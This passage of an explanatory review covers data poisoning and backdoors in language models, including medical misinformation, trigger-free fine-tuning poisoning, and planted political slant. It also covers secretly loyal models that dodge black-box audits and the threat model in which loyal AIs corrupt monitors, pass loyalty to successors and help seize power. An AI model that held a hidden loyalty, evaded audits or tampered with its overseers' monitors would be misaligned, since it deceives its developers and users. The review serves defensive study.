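In a smaller analysis of vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies also influence models' answers in their own languages. This influence is presumably useful, since a parent asking about vaccines needs the local schedule, but it suggests that false medical text could influence answers too.

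In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues trained a model on text that was 0.001% medical misinformation. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses. Another review, *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, warns that standard tests can't distinguish poisoned medical models from clean ones. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon whose team did the study, told his hospital, NYU Langone, that models are vulnerable because they rely heavily on unverified data.

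The measured harm was small. Even if 4.8% means about five extra harmful answers in every hundred, most answers stayed the same. The researchers also used adversarial prompts, designed to bring out harmful answers, so the result isn't the rate a patient with an ordinary question would face. But a small increase in a popular model could still hurt many people, and individual users probably wouldn't notice it.

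A share of 0.001% is also a lot of text in a large training set. In a set of 10 trillion tokens, it is 100 million tokens, or about 60,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. A fixed number of documents might be enough regardless of the training set's size, as with their nonsense backdoor. This seems less likely for false medical claims, because a larger training set also contains more correct statements about the same drugs and diseases.

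The team also developed a defense that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The defense depends on a large body of agreed facts. A similar database could catch an invented election date, but not an accurate answer that leaves out everything a government would dislike.

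### Chosen content without a secret phrase

Fine-tuning uses much less data than pretraining, so a handful of planted examples makes up a larger share of the data. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who slips examples into a public dataset that a company then uses for fine-tuning. They trained 12 open-weight models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught each model to insert a chosen year, animal, place or person's name into one kind of writing, such as poems.

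For poems, 11 of the 12 models included the item more than 70% of the time in the setting that worked best for each. The average across all settings was 38.8%, and on two story-writing tasks it was 22.0% and 12.3%. On average, the item appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to unrelated requests. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point on average, so they wouldn't have revealed the poisoning.

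Sun and colleagues say the attack has no trigger, because the user doesn't have to type a special phrase. In a broader sense the task is the trigger, since the behavior appears only when a user asks for a poem. This kind of trigger is more useful to an advertiser or a propagandist than a rare phrase, because ordinary users will set it off.

However, a program checked only whether the chosen items, which included Guatemala and the year 1997, appeared in the output, so the experiment didn't test promotion. A poem can mention Guatemala without encouraging anyone to go there. Teaching a model to recommend one company convincingly, in answers where the recommendation has to make sense, may be harder.

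The results also depend heavily on how the company trains the model. Nearly all of them come from LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. When the researchers trained all of a model's weights, average success fell from 43.1% to 4.7%. They think the poisoned examples have less influence when training can change the whole model. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was also ten times smaller for full training, and this could explain some of the drop.

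Training a model to predict the users' requests as well as the answers cut the attack's average success from 38.6% to 17.7%. But in the experiments on stealing private data, training only on the answers greatly reduced leaks. A company that fine-tunes on a mixture of its own records and downloaded examples can't get both benefits from this setting, so it still has to check the downloaded examples.

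### What an outsider gains from training data

Planted web pages might not reach answers that a chatbot writes without searching, and the ChatGPT logs in the fifth study give some idea of how many such answers there might be. In a sample of political conversations in Chinese, 50% of the requests were for writing, such as school essays and work documents, 30% were for information or opinions, and 18.4% were for help with proofreading, translation or summaries. Current chatbots search more than those in the logs did, but they can still write a routine essay or improve a translation without looking anything up.

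An outsider has to change the training data to slant those answers. It is much less clear whether an outsider without a national press could do so. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company in small models, but most of it disappeared after post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that planted beliefs did last, but they used far more poison than an outsider could easily place. The evidence from commercial models concerns text that a state and its press had produced in bulk for years.

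### Slant from the people who run or build the model

A company that runs a chatbot doesn't need to poison its training data, because it can slant every answer by editing the system prompt. The edit that made Grok bring up "white genocide" in May 2025 was easy to notice because Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations. An instruction to lean slightly in one direction on related questions would have been harder for users to notice. But anyone with access to the system prompt could still have read it, and users sometimes get chatbots to reveal their prompts.

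A prompt may also fail if the goal is to make a model promote outright falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, instructed several models to argue for conspiracy theories. Most of the models did so effectively, but GPT-5.2 almost always refused. A company that builds its product on someone else's model may therefore be able to add a slant by prompt but not a lie that the developer has trained the model to reject, whereas the developer can change the training.

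DeepSeek's R1 gives an idea of how much stronger direct control can be. Waight and colleagues found that R1's answers were more favorable to China than GPT-4o's for 99% of their prompts, in English as well as Chinese. By contrast, state media's influence on American models depended mainly on the prompt's language. R1's slant could come from its training data, from censorship rules that DeepSeek had to follow, or from both.

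Builders who publish open-weight models have a further reason to use training, because whoever downloads the model writes a new system prompt. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) studied such a builder in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. Most earlier researchers had imagined an outsider who attacks the builder and can poison only a small share of the data. A dishonest builder can poison as much of it as they like, and attacks the model's users.

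Das and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models to be negative or positive about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. In some versions the subject was the trigger, and in others the prompt also had to contain a particular word. An AI judge rated the answers' negativity from 0 to 1. The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.13. Training for a negative slant raised this to as much as 0.58 with only a small loss of general knowledge, while training for a positive slant never brought it below 0.10.

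The researchers conclude that positive slant is harder to train, partly because the original model was already fairly positive. This is difficult to judge on their scale, where a score of 0 means that an answer contains no negativity, so a neutral answer and an enthusiastic one can both score close to 0. In the Llama experiment with Chinese news, direct comparisons between answers readily showed a favorable slant.

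The researchers also tested two defenses. One retrains the suspect model, which sometimes left much of the negative slant in place and lowered the model's general knowledge. The other runs a clean model alongside the suspect one and replaces words that the suspect model favors much more strongly than the clean one does. This removed most of the slant without harming general knowledge. The clean model in the test was the one the attacker had started from. A user can get such a model if the builder altered a well-known open model, but not if the builder trained a new one from scratch.

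### What a hidden slant is worth

Persuasion experiments suggest that a slanted chatbot would be very valuable to an attacker. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in experiments with 19,145 participants that leading models changed people's views more than standard campaign advertisements did. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute study in which models moved opinions about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did.

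In experiments like these, participants have a conversation meant to change their minds, but a model with a hidden slant has to wait for the subject to come up, and it reveals the slant if it argues too hard. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compares the two situations. The 3,160 participants each received a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some also had one openly persuasive conversation afterward.

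Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have such a conversation.

The same fact makes the hidden slant look less feeble by comparison. Suppose that a share q of a chatbot's users would agree to an open political argument with it. Open persuasion then moves average opinion more than the slant only if

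q × 21 > 1

which means that q has to be above about 5%. The researchers also give the effects in standard deviations, 0.034 and 0.36, and on that measure q has to be above about 9%. If a chatbot has 100 million users and few of them want to argue about economic policy, the slant could win. A shift of 1 point would mean a million people giving a different answer.

This calculation takes a very small estimate from one policy and applies it to everyone, so it is only a rough guide. It may be too high, because the chatbot in the experiment always argued against the user's own view. A slant from training pushes in one direction, so it would not win over users who already agree. But the slant could last for years and cover many subjects. Nobody has tested whether the effects would add up over that time.

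Several writers doubt that AI persuasion has had much effect outside experiments. Tadepalli says there is no evidence of it in the real world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar but more tentative view, adding that it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive current systems are. These doubts are a good reason to distrust the largest estimates, but they are weak evidence against a hidden slant. Ordinary events move public opinion by more than 1 point, so a slant could shift opinion by that much without anyone noticing it in the polls. Waight and colleagues measured the slant in models' answers, not its effect on readers.

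False facts may be more useful to an attacker than slanted opinions. People who ask about a drug dose usually have no view to defend and may act on the first answer. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed conspiracy theories they were unsure about with models. Models that were allowed to lie and argued for the theories substantially raised belief in them, though later corrections reversed the effect. These were open conversations, so they don't show what a false statement made in passing would do.

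### How easy a slant is to find

Banerjee argues that political bias is easy to detect because it appears in many answers, which is mostly right statistically. Suppose a tester compares a suspect model's answers with those of a neutral model and records which answer in each pair is more favorable to some government. If the suspect model had no slant, its answer would be the more favorable one half the time. The table shows roughly how many pairs the tester would need for an 80% chance of detecting a slant, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate.

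| Share of pairs in which the suspect answer is more favorable | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 30 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 51% | 20,000 |

GPT-3.5's slant in Chinese was about as strong as the one in the first row. Even the number of tests in the last row is feasible if an AI model judges the answers, whereas finding a backdoor with a rare trigger can take millions of random tests. The unchanged benchmark scores in the medical study and *PoisonForge* don't contradict this, because those benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, not slant.

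Finding a neutral model to compare with is much harder. Waight and colleagues used the same model's answers in English, which reveals a slant only if it differs between languages. They note that a developer could remove this difference without removing the influence, for example by translating every question internally. A tester could use another company's model instead, but it probably trained on much of the same web text. Comparing models is therefore better at finding a slant that one company added than one that every company's model picked up from the web.

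How conspicuous the slant is also matters. Users quickly noticed Grok's replies about South Africa. They also publicized the historically inaccurate pictures that led Google to suspend Gemini's images of people, another case that Waight and colleagues mention. By contrast, GPT-3.5 was already describing China's government more favorably in Chinese when the researchers collected its answers in November 2023, and GPT-5.5 still showed the same kind of gap.

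Telling users about a chatbot's slant would probably reduce its influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants saw a persuasive chatbot's instructions before talking to it. They were less persuaded than participants without this warning on all 60 policy issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. When an operator slants a chatbot through its system prompt, users can be shown those instructions, but a model that absorbed its slant from state media has none to show, so a warning could describe only the pattern in its answers.

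## Models secretly loyal to one person or government

An attacker who slants a model's answers has to decide in advance which answers matter. A more ambitious attacker might want the model to secretly look for chances to help them in whatever job it is doing. Joe Kwon and colleagues discuss this threat in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML. Their online summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, defines a secret loyalty as one that someone gave the model on purpose and didn't disclose. The model could be loyal to a government, a company, or an executive at the company that built it.

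### How a loyalty differs from a backdoor

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties by how widely the loyalty is active and how freely the model chooses its actions. The loyalty may be active only when someone enters a particular password, or in every conversation. The model may be limited to one action fixed in training, or may do anything it judges useful to the principal. The table gives an example for each combination of these extremes.

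| | One fixed kind of action | Actions the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **Active only after a trigger** | A password makes the model write a particular security flaw | A password makes the model look for ways to help the principal |
| **Active all the time** | The model praises the principal whenever the subject comes up | The model looks for ways to help the principal in every task |

An attacker planting an ordinary backdoor, such as the one in *Sleeper Agents*, chooses the trigger and the behavior during training, whereas one instilling a broad loyalty supplies only a goal. A broad loyalty suits an attacker who can't predict what will be useful in two years, but it requires a model that can recognize an opportunity, judge the risk of getting caught and pick a suitable action.

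Secret loyalty can also be milder. According to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on AI systems with hidden goals, a loyal model might just do better work when it thinks a request comes from the principal, or trust the principal's claims too much.

### Training a loyalty to one politician

The main experiment so far produced a fairly narrow loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned three versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. They trained each model to encourage users with extreme views who wanted to act on them in ways that would help one politician, even through violence. Each model was supposed to refuse similar requests that would help a different politician, and to behave normally in all other conversations.

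All three models encouraged the user in about 70% of test conversations that met the conditions, but in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user wasn't extreme and at most 1% of conversations about another politician. An AI judge classified the answers. Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of its classifications by hand and disagreed with five, all of which had wrongly labeled an answer as loyal. The true rates are therefore probably a little lower.

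The loyalty took a training set of about 60,000 conversations, far more data than a simple backdoor needed. For the backdoor, fewer than 900 examples were enough to make the 7-billion-weight model answer one fixed sentence with another every time.

They then trained more copies of that model on mixtures of poisoned conversations and ordinary chat logs. With poison at 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data, the loyalty appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of the relevant test conversations. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

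The low percentages are less alarming than they seem, because each copy was trained on poisoned conversations about 48,000 times. The researchers lowered the share by adding clean conversations, about 1.5 million in the most diluted mixture. The extra clean data made little difference, as in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments. But those backdoors took 250 documents, and nobody has shown that a few hundred conversations could plant a loyalty.

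### Questioning the models

Lamerton and Roger next tested whether auditors could discover the loyalty without seeing the training data or the model's internal activity. They used five methods, such as asking the model directly whom it served, or writing the start of its answer and letting it continue. They tried ten prompts for each method, three times each on every model. The table shows how often a method revealed the loyalty, depending on what the auditor already knew.

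| What the auditor knew | Three main models | Three models with diluted poison |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| The situation that activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the situation | 0% to 17%, depending on method and model | 0% to 3% |

Even a 17% rate is useful to an auditor, because 5 of 30 answers to direct questions gave the loyalty away and one convincing confession is enough. Direct questions also worked on the other two main models, in 3 of 30 answers each. An auditor who suspected the right politician could have found the loyalty in all three models by asking each 30 direct questions. The diluted models were harder to catch because they gave at most one revealing answer in 30.

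A real auditor would have trouble knowing which confessions to believe, though, because models often invent hidden loyalties when asked leading questions. Lamerton and Roger knew the right answer, so they could discard the invented confessions, about a third of the answers their AI judge had flagged.

They also used Petri, a program that holds whole conversations with a model to look for bad behavior. When they gave Petri both the politician and the situation, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the main models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before it was trained to be loyal. An auditor therefore needs a comparison, such as the same test with other politicians' names. On the 7-billion-weight model, the politician it was loyal to stood out from four others on three of Petri's four scores.

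The diluted models showed the loyalty in only 3 of 60 Petri conversations, even though Petri had full information about it. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that the behavior doesn't appear reliably outside conversations like those in their test set. A loyalty that stays inactive when a tester acts out the right situation may also stay inactive with most real users. So the audits failed partly because the loyalty was weak, which makes the result less worrying for now.

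Stronger auditing tools have had more success on a wider range of behaviors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One of these was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator, allowed ten guesses at each model's behavior, succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat and 58% with the best additional tool. These averages include behaviors as obvious as constant flattery, so they don't show how often the investigator would find a loyalty to Russia.

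### Inspecting the training data

Examining the training data worked much better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate 100 random conversations from each mixture on how concerning each one was as training data. They didn't tell it to look for a loyalty or a politician.

| Share of poisoned data | Conversations with the highest concern rating | Of these, poisoned |
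|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

These numbers are tiny, and the monitor seems to have missed many poisoned conversations. A random sample of 100 conversations from the first mixture should contain about 12 poisoned ones, and the monitor gave the highest rating to 5 of them. But a developer doesn't have to catch them all. If the monitor performed similarly on all of the most diluted mixture, it would flag thousands of poisoned conversations, and anyone reading them would soon notice that the same politician kept appearing.

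Detecting the poison would be harder if an outsider had hidden it in web text. The monitor gave its highest rating to about 2% of the clean conversations, so if 0.001% of the data were poisoned and the monitor caught 40% of that, only about one flagged item in 5,000 would be poison. The poisoned conversations in this experiment also openly encouraged extreme acts, whereas other research has shown that traits can pass to a model through harmless-looking data. Data inspection is a good first defense against a careless insider, but it can't show that a dataset is safe.

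### The argument that a loyalty could help someone seize power

People who study secret loyalties worry mostly about models helping someone seize power, a larger danger than encouraging a few extremists. Tom Davidson and two co-authors at the research organization Forethought argued in 2025 that models secretly loyal to a leader could help that leader carry out a coup. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, describes how this might happen. A loyal model helps develop new AI systems and tampers with the process so that its successors share its loyalty. Eventually, all of the developer's most capable systems serve the same person and seize power.

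The argument depends on at least six premises, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

1. **Someone can give a model a broad loyalty.** The experiments show this only for narrow loyalties and mild preferences. Kwon and colleagues consider it an open question whether current methods could produce a model that decides for itself when and how to help.
2. **The loyalty survives later training.** Some backdoors have survived safety training. Lamerton and Roger planted their loyalty in already finished assistants, so their main results don't show whether it would last through a developer's own post-training.
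3. **The developer doesn't discover it.** In January 2026 Forethought thought that audits which only question a model could probably catch a loyalty. The experiment with Qwen, published in May, is evidence against this, although it used fairly small models and short audits.
4. **AI does nearly all the work of developing AI.** This isn't true yet, but *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes leading models as increasingly automating the development of their successors.
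5. **A loyal model can pass its loyalty on unnoticed.** Nobody has demonstrated this from start to finish. The nearest case is the bias in DeepSeek-R1's code, which spread to a smaller model, apparently by accident.
6. **The loyal systems can then seize power.** No experiment has tested this, and it depends on how much authority people have given to AI by then.

The last two premises are speculative, but inheritance matters a great deal if it is possible. If each model passed its loyalty to the next, an attacker would need to succeed only once, while a normal backdoor lasts only as long as the model that contains it.

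Banerjee adds in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) that a secretly loyal model's best strategy would probably be to behave well for a long time and act only once it had enough influence. If so, the absence of incidents isn't very reassuring. The argument is also hard to refute, because a secretly loyal model that was still waiting to act would look the same as a model with no secret loyalty.

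### Whether models are capable enough

Banerjee and Aarne wrote in mid-2026 that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker. Forethought agrees that these attacks could become catastrophic only once AI is much more capable, roughly matching human experts at AI research. Forethought still wants researchers to develop defenses in advance, and Banerjee expects the risk to become serious within a few years.

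He also thinks attackers will probably wait until AI can do AI research, because until then a loyal model can't pass its loyalty on. An attacker would need such an AI's help anyway, since planting a broad loyalty is likely too difficult for one researcher. This gives defenders an unusual advantage, because the attacker would have to instruct the AI in ordinary language, and a company could look for those instructions in its employees' chat logs.

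The attacker might also not get the loyalty they wanted, because training sometimes produces unintended behavior. In Banerjee's example, someone who tried to make a model favor Kim Jong Un might end up with one that supports dictators in general, which would expose the attack. He doesn't expect this to stop attackers, because the narrow loyalties that researchers have trained mostly worked as intended.

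A test can show that a model encourages the right users, but the attacker also needs to know what the model will do with real power, in situations that nobody has tested. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that the attacker and the developer could both lose if the attacker hands power to systems that turn out to have some other goal. It adds that many attackers might accept a 90% risk of this for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

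### Whether an outsider could plant a loyalty

The amount of data needed is a serious obstacle for an outsider. Lamerton and Roger used tens of thousands of conversations to plant a narrow loyalty, and they controlled the training. An outsider would have to get comparable material into the training data through the public web. In the study of hidden commands, poisoning with fewer than half a million documents had no demonstrated effect, even when the goal was a single fixed action with a natural trigger. Nobody has published an experiment in which poisoned web text gave a model any kind of loyalty.

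However, instilling a secret loyalty might take much less data in a more capable model. A large model has already learned who the leader of a major country is, what that leader wants, and how people behave when they secretly work for someone, so the attacker only has to connect this knowledge to the model's own behavior. There is little evidence so far that more capable models need less data. The loyalty appeared at almost exactly the same rate in Qwen models of very different sizes, although the experiment wasn't designed to find the smallest amount of data each one needed.

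### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Kwon and colleagues give one example of a deployed model that behaved as if it had a special relationship with one person. In July 2025, Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it hadn't intended this and that the behavior came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

If xAI is right, this wasn't a secret loyalty under the paper's definition, which requires someone to have caused it deliberately. Looking up a person's opinion is also much less than working for that person. But the example shows that a company can release a model that gives one person's views special weight without intending it to.

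Accidents like this could make deliberate attacks harder to prove. If models sometimes develop a preference for their own company's chief executive, finding such a preference isn't strong evidence that anyone planted it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that a loyalty would be more incriminating if it seemed designed to stay hidden, or if the principal were someone who rarely appears in the training data.

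### Why the threat may be addressable

The position paper's main reason for optimism is that testers can list the people and governments with the means and motive to make a model secretly loyal to them, whereas a model that goes wrong by accident could have almost any goal. Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes everyone at the leading companies with access to training.

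With such a list of 25 principals, an auditor could ask 30 direct questions about each, or 750 in total. Judging by the Qwen results, this would have been enough to get confessions from the three main models, but would probably have missed at least one of the diluted models. A more thorough search would test each principal in many possible situations. With 200 situations and 20 conversations for each combination, 25 principals would require 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical and suggest that auditors start with the most likely candidates.

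Defenders have other advantages they wouldn't have against an accidental fault. A loyal model may need to recognize its principal, so testers could impersonate the principal and see how the model behaves. The risk of being fired or prosecuted may deter attackers. Banerjee points out that one attacker is unlikely to corrupt every company's models, so a government could have models from different companies check each other's work. This would stop working if one company got far ahead of the rest, which he thinks is more likely than not.

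Monitoring a secretly loyal model while it works could limit it to small, subtle acts, but someone with access to training could corrupt the monitor too. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites a study in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a safety filter. Kwon and colleagues therefore recommend that governments get their testing tools from a different source than the models they test, and that AI companies restrict access to training even for their own executives.

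### Insiders with their own access to training

An attacker who wants a model to keep serving a hidden principal has to change the model itself. Jailbreaks and prompt injections can't produce lasting loyalty, and if an employee wrote the loyalty into the system prompt, colleagues could read it.

The attacker doesn't have to poison the developer's training data. An insider could train a separate copy to be loyal and replace the real model with it. The copy would never have gone through the company's audits. Forethought suspects that leading AI companies don't yet reliably prevent such swaps, and says that if so, swapping is probably the easiest way to get a secretly loyal model into use.

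Banerjee worries most about company leaders and about governments that have secretly placed people inside AI companies. Senior executives and technical leads can reach the training systems directly and may be able to get around security and monitoring. Their jobs will also be among the last that AI takes over. Outsiders need poisoned data more, but they are the least likely to be able to plant something as general as a loyalty.

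Insiders might also want a planted phrase that stops a model from refusing any request. Executives need one less, because they can already use versions of the model that don't refuse anything. A less senior employee could use one as a step toward planting a loyalty in a later model. Forethought considers such a phrase more dangerous than ordinary access to an unrestricted model, because it might also work on the copies that the company uses to watch for attacks. It considers the phrase less worrying than a secret loyalty, but possibly much harder to defend against.

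If a company makes it impossible to swap models, even an insider has to poison the training data to get a secret loyalty into the official training run. The company can defend against this by keeping a complete, tamper-proof record of its training data, so that it can filter the data before training and search it again if an audit finds something strange. Forethought thinks companies will more likely than not have both protections by the time a secret loyalty could be catastrophic, partly because AI will have made them easier to build. It is less hopeful if superhuman AI arrives in the next few years, because companies may have prevented swaps by then but not yet started keeping complete records.
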